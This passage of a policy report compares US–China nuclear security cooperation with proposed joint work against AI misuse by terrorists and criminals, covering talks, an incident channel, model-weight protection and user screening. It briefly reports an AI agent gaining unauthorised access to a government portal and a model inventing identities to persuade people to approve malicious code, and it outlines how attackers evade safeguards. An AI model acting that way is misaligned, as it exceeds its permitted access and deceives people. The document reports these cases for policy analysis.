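The US–Soviet rivalry was worse than the US–China one, yet the two superpowers worked together during the Cold War to draft the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to discourage South Africa from testing a bomb. The Quincy Institute argues that the great powers reached many such agreements out of self-interest, despite deep distrust. The likely difference from the US–China work is that both superpowers badly wanted to prevent new nuclear states, whereas many Chinese experts regarded nuclear terrorism as somebody else's problem.

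The joint work could withstand considerable friction between the two countries, but not the general hostility that followed. It is hard to predict how bad relations can get before such work stops. Calling relations before 2018 "tolerable" merely because the projects continued is circular, since tolerable relations are supposed to explain why they continued.

### Lasting results and lasting cooperation

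Whether the joint work survived US–China rivalry depends on whether we count its results or the cooperation that produced them. The converted reactors are the result least likely to be reversed. Ghana and Nigeria have sent their weapons-grade uranium back to China, and it will not go back to them just because the US and China have stopped talking.

Equipment and training need more upkeep. The experts at the Stanley Foundation meeting stressed that security is never finished, and one described it as 80% culture and 20% equipment. If that is roughly right, the sensors the Americans left behind are worth much less without managers who take the threat seriously. The Beijing centre is more valuable than any single set of detectors because it can keep teaching managers to do that. But Thorpe thinks the two governments would find it extremely hard to build anything similar together now.

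Apart from container screening, the main cooperation to outlast the official talks was between experts. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026) summarises work between Chinese agencies and American universities and laboratories from 2014 to 2020. This work continued for about two years after the last official round. The separate dialogue that NTI helps to organise was still meeting in 2026. These contacts are much smaller than the official cooperation they replaced.

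The governments stopped even though they had a legal basis to continue. In October 2020 Einhorn described the PUNT agreement as still in place, which makes June 2023 a more likely expiry date than June 2018. Senior officials did not meet for at least two years after the last talks, despite a valid agreement, a new training centre and a common interest in stopping terrorists.

### How much seven cases can prove

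The table has seven cases and seven features. Even if every feature were a yes or no, they could combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so the cases cover only a small fraction of the possibilities. The features also tend to occur together. Nearly all the civilian projects exposed few secrets and left China or another host in charge, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these two features helped.

The cases are also not independent. The same agencies ran several of them, often under the same agreement, and the decline in relations after 2018 affected all those still under way. The sample in effect contains two breaks in cooperation, in 1999 and after 2018, and only one case with a military partner. It omits projects that governments rejected or never proposed, which probably makes the successful design look more reliable than it was.

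The comparison with Russia helps, but it adds only one more country, and judgements about the prospects for cooperation can quickly become outdated. RAND's ratings, from research finished in September 2020, showed more room for American cooperation with Russia than with China, but Russia invaded Ukraine less than 18 months later.

Direct evidence about motives is more useful than counting cases. Some exists for the failure to restart the laboratory exchange, because Hu Side told Hecker what General Qian wanted and why. Nothing comparable has been published about the missing round of talks in 2019. Rivalry was the likely cause if one government refused to attend, but if nobody sent an invitation, the talks may have ended through neglect, which a determined official could have prevented.

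## The US–China talks on AI misuse by non-state actors

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By early December there was no public evidence that the channel had begun operating or that the dialogue's next session, due in November, had taken place. American and Chinese experts outside government have proposed more detailed plans for keeping terrorists and criminals from misusing AI.

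### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024–2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Chinese contributor Zheng Lefeng writes that the meeting had no substantive outcome. Zheng blames different views of the threat, different policies and political change in the United States.

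In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic but thinks it shows that the two countries can agree on risks that neither can accept. The agreement covered only the two countries' own weapons and did not address terrorists or criminals. Zheng also reports that the 2025 meeting between Xi and President Donald Trump in Busan, South Korea, produced an explicit call for more cooperation on AI.

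Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, found only "uncertain promise" in the new channels for consultation.

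The two governments also described the wider relationship differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May called for "strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity", while Chinese officials usually put "respect" first. In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments could claim stability while meaning different things by it.

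That ambiguity matters for the AI talks because China treats them as part of the wider US–China relationship. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them "integral" to it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China could therefore suspend the AI talks over an unrelated dispute, as it may have done with the arms control talks that began in 2023.

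### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept American restrictions on chip exports out of the talks, and that Beijing had not yet accepted the idea.

China's commerce ministry described the conversation as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two governments had already held official talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, headed the two sides (National Business Daily, 2026). Tying the dialogue to the trade talks gives AI senior attention and regular meetings,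 but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the dialogue.

The governments announced their agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
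| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version kept the ordinary one. The two governments probably mean the same technology, though the wording could still matter. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and a criminal can commit fraud with a much weaker one. If negotiators ever took the American term literally, the channel would not cover most criminal misuse.

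Neither version of the agreement mentions terrorists or criminals. The closest official statement came from Xi, who told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

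A Chinese state-media account, Yuyuan Tantian, described the next steps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It expected three topics for November:

- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major one;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one;
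- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI.

That account's examples of incidents are models that escape or that people can no longer control. If criminals in a third country used an American model to attack a Chinese bank, the model would be doing what its users asked. The attack might therefore not count as an incident under such a definition, although it could fit Bessent's description. The governments would need to settle whether such attacks count before the channel could be much use against non-state actors.

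### Whether the November session took place

Both governments seemed to want a result on AI when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome. On 10 November Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

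The leaders met on 19 November and did discuss AI, but the accounts of what they agreed differ:

| Source | Account of the AI discussion |
|---|---|
| BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition |
| Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
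| Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

These accounts are compatible, but they do not amount to a single agreement. The Chinese account gives Xi's view of what the countries should do, and refers to human control of AI in general rather than to military decisions. Bessent described an agreement during a television interview. BigGo Finance, a news-summary site, is a weak source for the guardrails. None of the three describes a new measure against terrorists or criminals.

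There is no public record of a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a photo caption that still described the next session as set for November. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

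A delay of a few weeks would not mean much by itself, but the official nuclear security talks also ended with a missed round that neither government explained. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They may also have to decide there whether to extend their trade truce, which expires in January, and tariffs would then take some of their attention away from AI.

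### Which kinds of misuse are at issue

In the Brookings collection, the American contributor Kyle Chan describes how AI could give terrorists and criminals "malicious uplift", meaning an increase in the harm they can do. Three kinds of misuse are especially relevant to the talks.

In a cyberattack, an AI model can search computer systems for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Attackers could simultaneously run hundreds or thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) against a bank or power company.

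**Biological and chemical weapons.** A model could help people without training obtain materials and follow laboratory procedures. Specialised tools for designing proteins or viruses might also help a skilled group make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people. Chan adds that AI could help attackers with dispersal, otherwise a major obstacle.

**Fraud** is the most ordinary of the dangers, and police in both countries already deal with it. Criminals can use a model to impersonate a colleague or relative and adapt the messages to each of thousands of victims.

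Chan's wider list includes disinformation, choosing targets, planning attacks and small autonomous drones.

How much AI helps attackers depends on what they could do without it. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, defines uplift relative to a person's existing skills. An expert hacker may gain mostly speed, while a beginner may gain abilities that would have taken years to learn. The best test would give similar people the same task, with and without a model, and compare the results. Chan reports no such test. He argues from what models can do, noting that for a few hundred dollars anyone can use a model that programs better than nearly all humans.

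Events in 2026 support this argument for cyberattacks and fraud. ChinaTechNews reports that in June an agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that a model from Anthropic, also an American company, had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. These incidents show that models can already carry out intrusion and impersonation, which criminals need, although neither was a case of misuse because no criminal was directing the system. They do not show how much a particular criminal would gain, since developers also try to block harmful requests.

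These incidents are much weaker evidence about biological weapons. An attacker still has to obtain materials, grow an organism and keep it alive, and a chatbot cannot do that work. Qi argues that AI design tools become most dangerous when laboratories have weak oversight and people can get materials across borders. Governments can therefore reduce the danger without changing any AI model, for example by checking who orders synthetic DNA. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, recommends screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA.

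After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and said cyberattackers were using them, but the report of his remarks does not identify the attackers. Both governments have a reason to stop criminals, but the United States can hardly expect China's help if the attackers work for the Chinese state.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Participants in the dialogue wrote all four essays in the Brookings collection. The essays predate the 2026 summits, and Zheng was still urging the governments to revive their official talks. Chan makes three main proposals, which the other contributors broadly support.

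Chan first proposes common safety guidelines for releasing AI models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks the least restrictive model. If nine powerful models refuse to help design a toxin and a tenth does not, the attacker will use the tenth. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so a standard covering both countries would remove many of the attacker's options. It would work less well for models that users can download and alter, because users can remove the safeguards.

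Chan's second proposal is for governments and companies to share information about people who try to misuse AI, which could include examples of harmful requests, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and sometimes the names of suspects. For example, a Chinese company that caught a user trying to break into hospital networks could describe the method to American companies, which could then check whether their own customers were using it. Chan points out that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

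The third is an emergency channel. Chan's main worry is that terrorists or criminals might attack one country and make the attack seem to come from the other. Officials could use the channel to ask whether the other government was responsible, exchange technical evidence and avoid retaliating against the wrong target. A denial would not be proof, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility, but evidence that the other side could check would make it more credible.

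Chan also wants regular exchanges on the channel when there is no emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Officials who already know each other can clear up a false alarm more easily, and routine use would reveal practical problems, such as nobody answering at night.

By early December 2026 the governments had adopted only part of this programme:

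| Proposal | Official position |
|---|---|
| Common safety guidelines | None. Bessent expected the two sides to compare testing methods |
| Sharing information on malicious users | No known arrangement specific to AI |
| Emergency channel | Agreed in September, with no public evidence that it is working |
| Regular discussion of AI risks | One session in September, and no public record of another |

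Chinese and US police already cooperate against telephone and online fraud. In Shenzhen, Xi said this work had "yielded positive results" and could go further. Xinhua's account does not link it to AI, but investigators who work together on scams will come across scammers who use AI, so fraud may be the easiest place to begin sharing information on AI misuse.

Abiri suggests that the official dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Chan's first proposal, and Bessent has already put pre-release testing on the American agenda. But comparing test methods is much easier than agreeing on a shared rule, because it would not require either government to restrict its own companies.

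### The Chinese participants' conditions

Qi sets three conditions for cooperation. It should address specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help in making pathogens, and leave out political values. It should proceed in small steps, starting with similar safeguards in each country, limited technical exchanges and joint discussions of hypothetical crises. Finally, it should not hold back economic development or widen the technological gap between countries.

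Washington should find the first two conditions acceptable. The third could cause trouble, because Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", and Zheng also warns against comprehensive efforts to deny countries technology. Neither mentions American chip controls, but they are an obvious example. A demand to relax them in return for cooperation would probably fail. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The two sides avoided this problem in September by leaving chips out of the AI talks, which seems more practical.

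Zheng's main reservation is that cooperation between the two countries will not be enough, because attackers can turn to poorly regulated AI systems elsewhere. Zheng wants the United States and China to agree on "red lines" for the most dangerous uses and then promote them through the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Qi adds that many developing countries are exposed to cybercrime but have few means to fight it, so they would need technical help as well as rules.

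This is close to official Chinese policy. Guo said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, although China was willing to keep talking to the United States. A wider agreement would leave attackers fewer places to operate from, but it would take longer to negotiate. The two governments could agree on how to use their own incident channel without waiting for the wider agreement.

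### Objections and replies

Sharing information about attackers can reveal secrets. If a company shares a request that almost defeated its safeguards, the recipient also learns how to get around them. Naming a suspect may reveal that an intelligence agency was watching that person, and the suspect may even work for the government that receives the warning. Qi acknowledges that state and non-state activity overlap, and recommends small, well-defined projects partly because they limit each country's "security exposure". Chan thinks even limited information would help. Companies could, for example, describe a general method of attack but leave out names and working instructions. This would reduce the risk but make it harder for the other country to find the people responsible.

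The governments may also disagree about who is malicious. Chan's examples include false rumours spread by chatbots, but one government may call something a false rumour when the other sees it as political criticism. American companies would have good reason not to give Chinese police the names of users because of what those users wrote. It would be safer to start with hacking and attempts to make biological weapons, which both countries treat as serious crimes.

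A broader objection is that neither government trusts the other's motives. Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media called similar American warnings "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. Shortly before a November technology conference in Wuzhen, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

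Zheng replies that the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from third parties, which does not require either country to slow its own AI development. Bessent used similar reasoning about the military agreement, saying that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". O'Hanlon is less confident. He supports Chan's measures but thinks they are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement they can both accept. Cooperation on AI might never start if it had to wait for such a settlement. The nuclear work went ahead for years without one, though it ended with the general decline in relations after 2018.

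A memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the charge is correct, American companies have reason to be careful about technical exchanges with China, because details of how they train or test a model could help a competitor copy it.

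The accusation is a weaker argument against the incident channel, because an official can warn of an attack without describing how a model works. Common guidelines need not reveal much either, since they could list the kinds of help a model must refuse and leave the method to each company. Each government could then check the other country's publicly available models by asking them for prohibited help, without seeing their code. These tests would not cover models that companies keep for their own use, and they might miss a clever way around the safeguards.

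## Which parts of the nuclear model carry over to AI

Joint exercises, training and small projects run by civilian agencies are the parts of the nuclear work that carry over best to AI. The main technical method of nuclear security, locking up a scarce material, works only for AI models that companies keep on their own computers. Anyone can download many other powerful models, and nobody can collect the copies afterwards.

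Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection on AI and non-state actors, attributes the success of nuclear non-proliferation against terrorists partly to strict controls on materials and technology, partly to the requirement that governments regulate the companies and people in their territory, and partly to the major powers' agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng argues that this experience cannot be applied directly to AI, which is cheap to use, has many civilian purposes and spreads through ordinary commerce. This objection applies most strongly to material controls. The other two factors depend less on the properties of uranium, since a government can regulate an AI company just as it can regulate a reactor operator.

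### Guarding uranium and guarding model weights

The closest AI counterpart to highly enriched uranium is a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission. After the May 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

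Of the three parts of MPC&A, protection and control carry over fairly well. A company can lock its server rooms, screen its staff and require two people to approve access to the model weights. Accounting carries over badly. An inventory can reveal that a kilogram of uranium has been stolen, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The company therefore has to detect the copy as it leaves the company's systems.

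Speed matters a great deal here. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in all. The time a thief needs depends on how fast data can leave the building:

at 1.25 gigabytes per second: 2,000 ÷ 1.25 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

at 1 megabyte per second: 2,000,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

The numbers are invented, but the principle is one Sandia taught for nuclear sites: guards must be able to respond before an intruder can finish. A cap on outgoing data slows a thief, as a thick vault door does. It doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive, so the company also needs physical checks.

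*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights. These might cover encryption, secure hardware and ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. The paper cites nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent for such checks. It advises keeping the standards general so that neither side reveals weaknesses in its defences.

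A harder problem is that each country suspects the other of trying to steal its AI models. China was not trying to steal American uranium, so American experts could show Chinese guards how to protect a vault without endangering American vaults. But American AI companies are guarding their models against China as well as terrorists. In this respect, model weights are more like warhead designs than uranium, and suspected theft of warhead designs ended the laboratory exchange in 1999. Despite that suspicion, the two countries could still work on general standards, but they probably could not hold a joint demonstration at a leading AI company.

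Advanced chips are more like uranium than model weights are, because they are scarce and countable. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model, and Kyle Chan notes that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the United States and China. But a terrorist group that can download a finished model does not need to train one. Washington also restricts chip sales to hold back China, which makes chips a poor subject for cooperation.

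### Screening containers and screening users

AI companies can look for dangerous requests among millions of ordinary ones, much as customs officers look for dangerous cargo among millions of ordinary containers. The division of labour at Shanghai, where Chinese officers opened the containers, would also suit AI. Chinese companies could check their own users and pass on only what they found.

Innocent alarms are a problem in both cases. Suppose that an AI service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious attacks. Its software flags 80% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else:

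innocent users flagged per attacker found = 100,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 80 = 1,250

That is far fewer than the 47,500 innocent alarms per real source in the starting case for Yangshan, though both results depend on invented figures. A second check is also much cheaper. If another program reviews the flagged conversations, clears 99% of the innocent users and still flags 90% of the attackers, investigators are left with about 1,000 innocent people and 72 attackers. Each of those innocent people has still lost some privacy, whereas checking a load of ceramic tiles intrudes little on anyone's privacy.

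Attackers can get around the screening by dividing a plan into harmless-looking questions and spreading them over several accounts or companies, so that no single company sees enough to worry about. Chan's proposal to share information about malicious users would help most against this tactic. It would not help against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because no company sees those requests.

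The dispute over routine data at Yangshan would probably recur, since Chinese and American AI companies would be at least as protective of their customers' conversations as China was of its scanning records. Agreed testers could check that the screening works by sending staged requests to each other's services without warning and seeing whether the companies report them. A customs service can test its officers in much the same way, by sending a harmless radioactive source through the gate.

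The Container Security Initiative also relied on the United States' control over access to its market. No such leverage exists when someone in a third country downloads a model from a Chinese or American website.

### Converting a reactor and removing a dangerous ability

Ghana's new reactor core gave experimenters the neutrons they needed without weapons-usable uranium. The equivalent for AI would be a model that keeps its useful skills but cannot help anyone make a pathogen or break into a power company. Developers can try to achieve this in several ways:

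| Method | Closest nuclear equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse, or block dangerous requests with separate software | Guards around an unconverted reactor | The ability is still there, and someone with the weights can remove the safeguards |
| Leave dangerous texts out of the training data | Building the reactor for LEU from the start | A user may supply the missing texts or train the model on them |
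| Change a finished model so that it loses specific knowledge ("unlearning") | Replacing the core | The knowledge may survive in part or return with further training |

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Adding these safeguards is more like guarding a reactor than converting it to low-enriched uranium. They can work well while Anthropic controls access to the model, just as guards can protect highly enriched uranium for decades.

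The comparison is weakest where useful and dangerous skills overlap. Researchers using reactors needed neutrons and did not care how enriched the fuel was, but a program that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences, and that group grew to 150 in 15 countries. If the company had removed the dangerous skill, the defenders would have lost it too. Some biological knowledge is probably easier to separate, because few legitimate users need instructions for making a virus spread more easily.

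Removal also has to happen before a model is released. Ghana flew its old reactor core back to China, but a developer cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers. Testing a model before anyone can download it is therefore a sensible counterpart to the zero-power tests in Beijing.

China would resist a general ban on downloadable models. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open, and that China would see American pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the two countries work together to make safeguards in open models harder to remove, which they call an unsolved technical problem. Both countries would gain from a solution, though each would have to accept that the other could use it too.

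### A training centre without a shared laboratory

The Beijing centre taught people to protect nuclear material without giving either country access to the other's weapons sites. An AI centre could follow the same rule by teaching investigators, hospital staff and bank security teams to recognise and stop AI-assisted attacks. Trainees could practise defending a mock bank network against attacks generated by a model that anyone can already download. Sandia National Laboratories, which advised on the Beijing centre's mock processing plant, has already addressed the wider subject in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

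Joint testing of the most advanced models would be much riskier. Bucknall and colleagues judge it harder than agreeing on common procedures, partly because testers may need privileged access to models and testing systems, which a hostile partner could sabotage. Testers may also reveal the techniques they use to get the best performance out of a model when measuring its dangers, and the other side could use these to build a stronger model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

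General testing software is less sensitive. The British government's AI safety institute and a Singaporean foundation have each published software for running tests, and Bucknall and colleagues think sharing such software probably reveals little. American and Chinese specialists could run the same harmless tests on the same public models and compare results, without sharing their tests for weapons-related skills.

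Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a far more ambitious proposal, that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. The Beijing centre is a poor precedent for this because it helped China guard nuclear material it already had, while a joint laboratory would produce the technology the two countries are competing over. A closer nuclear comparison would be a shared weapons laboratory, which neither government ever considered.

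### Joint work in third countries

In Ghana and Nigeria, the United States and China removed dangerous material at the owners' request and left them with working reactors. With AI, there is no single object to remove, but the two countries could help others investigate AI-assisted fraud, protect hospital networks or check who orders synthetic DNA. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, compares such work to public health, where laboratories, companies and governments in many countries warn one another about outbreaks.

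Commercial rivalry would complicate AI projects more than it did the reactor conversions. Only China made fuel for the MNSRs, so nobody had to choose between suppliers. But American and Chinese companies both want developing countries to adopt their AI models, so a training course could easily become a sales campaign. The two governments also promote rival institutions. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that some in Washington see China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a response to the American-led group Pax Silica.

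Projects that do not require the host to choose a model would avoid much of this. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests making the two countries' methods of labelling AI-generated content compatible. Police in Ghana could then check a suspicious video with one tool, whichever country's model had made it. Such projects would still lack an organiser like the IAEA, which supported the reactor conversions from planning to transport. The UN's new scientific panel on AI can assess dangers, but it does not run field projects.

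### How much the differences matter

The differences between nuclear material and AI affect some instruments far more than others. The last column of this table gives rough judgements.

| Difference | Consequence | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| No scarce material that every attacker needs | Controls at the source stop fewer people | Very high for downloadable models, lower for guarded ones |
| Copies cost almost nothing | One leak can supply any number of users | Very high |
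| Nobody can recall downloaded weights | Safeguards must be ready before release | Very high |
| Private companies hold the technology | Officials cannot promise much without them | Moderate, since governments can regulate companies |
| Safety knowledge may reveal capability | Technical exchanges can help a competitor | High for joint testing, low for emergency procedures |
| Compliance is hard to verify | Each side must take more on trust | Moderate |
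| The technology changes quickly | Slow projects are out of date when they finish | High |

Verification matters less than some comparisons with arms control suggest. The US–China nuclear security work had little of it, and the Americans never learned how well most Chinese sites were guarded. The work went ahead because China had its own reasons to protect its material. Similarly, a government that wants to stop criminals from using AI to attack its banks will try to do so without inspections. Verification is a greater concern for treaties that limit weapons. Michael O'Hanlon rightly observes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint of nuclear facilities, and *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) adds that counting missiles is much easier than discovering everything an algorithm can do.

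Private ownership creates what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the technology but only governments can act in a national crisis. The 2024 talks in Geneva illustrate the problem. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted towards politics and trade. Each delegation needs both. The port programmes suggest that governments can manage private ownership. Shipping lines are private too, and CBP required them to hand over their cargo details.

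The overlap between safety and capability is harder to remove through regulation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. A test of whether a model can help hackers could also be used to train it to do so. Research into how models work internally, which is meant to make them more trustworthy, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Even a pure safety improvement can have an unwanted effect, because an army may use a more reliable system in more dangerous places. RAND therefore prefers discussions of risk management and incident reporting. This problem was milder in nuclear security, where a better fence sensor does not make a bomb more powerful.

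Nuclear security cooperation could move slowly because uranium does not change. Yangshan took six years from memorandum to opening, and an agreement about particular AI models would be obsolete long before that much time had passed. Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalls that one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. AI agreements should therefore specify procedures, such as whom to call and what to tell them, and leave experts to list dangerous abilities and update the list every few months.

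### From teacher and learner to near peers

When nuclear cooperation began, the United States led the field and China was, in Hecker's description, a latecomer eager to learn, so the Americans naturally became the teachers. In AI the gap is much smaller. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that came close to the best American ones.

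Because the two countries are nearly equal, neither would be receiving aid, so the resentment that damaged the American programme in Russia is less likely. Each also has something to teach the other. In January 2025, RAND thought the United States clearly led in technical safety but could learn from China's experience of incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required in some form.

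It also makes each leak more damaging. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of what the Americans know, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. After Kimi K3 appeared, people in Washington accused Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on a better one's answers), and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Hecker's history suggests that an exchange can also transfer valuable knowledge even if nobody reveals a secret.

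The more encouraging difference is that both governments now seem worried at the same time. The Americans had to spend years persuading Chinese specialists to take nuclear terrorism seriously. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh see signs of a more equal concern about AI. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos appears to have changed attitudes in Washington, and in 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh argue that shared concern is the best protection against either side demanding concessions merely for taking part. The two governments' fears may not match exactly, however, because Chinese leaders have particularly stressed losing control of the technology, which is a different risk from criminals using it.

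### A worked example: a joint exercise on an AI-assisted attack

Qi recommends small, separate steps that build trust through practice. One of the first could be a joint discussion of an imaginary crisis, similar to an exercise the two countries have already held on cybercrime. In December 2015 they agreed to hold that table-top exercise to learn about each other's "authorities, processes and procedures", according to the joint summary in "The World and Japan" Database (2015). They held it in April 2016, and a later summary, kept by the National Security Archive, describes it as "informative and effective" and records plans for a second.

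Suppose a criminal group in a third country downloads a Chinese model, removes its safeguards and uses it to find a flaw in payment software that American and Chinese banks use. It also uses stolen accounts at an American AI company to write convincing messages to bank employees. The group attacks American banks through rented servers in China and Chinese banks through rented servers in the United States, so each government at first suspects the other.

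Elmgren and Koh suggest the first two pairs of participants in this table for a real incident channel, because the police dealt with each other in the earlier cybercrime talks and the companies would see the attack first.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Technical advice | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers | Cyberspace Administration of China, the leading AI regulator |
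| Criminal investigation | Justice Department | Ministry of Public Security |
| Private sector | One AI company and one bank | One AI company and one bank |

The exercise could take a single day:

1. An American bank reports the attack, and the American team sends a first notice to the Chinese team within an hour.
2. The Chinese team acknowledges it and grades its seriousness. The two sides compare their grades and discuss any difference.
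3. Each side asks the other to preserve the records of the rented servers, and finds out which agency has the legal power to order this.
4. The organisers introduce a false clue that points to a Chinese military unit. The American team must decide whether to ask about it, and through whom.
5. Everyone reviews how long the replies took, who was missing and which requests the other side misunderstood.

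The most difficult decisions concern what to tell the other side:

| Exchange | Withhold |
|---|---|
| When the attack began and what kinds of systems it affected | Details of how each bank defends itself |
| Which model the attackers used, and whether they removed its safeguards | The weights of private models, and working instructions for removing safeguards |
| Addresses of the attacking servers and samples of the malicious code | Intelligence sources and methods |
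| Steps that stopped the attack | Names of account holders, unless police make a formal request |
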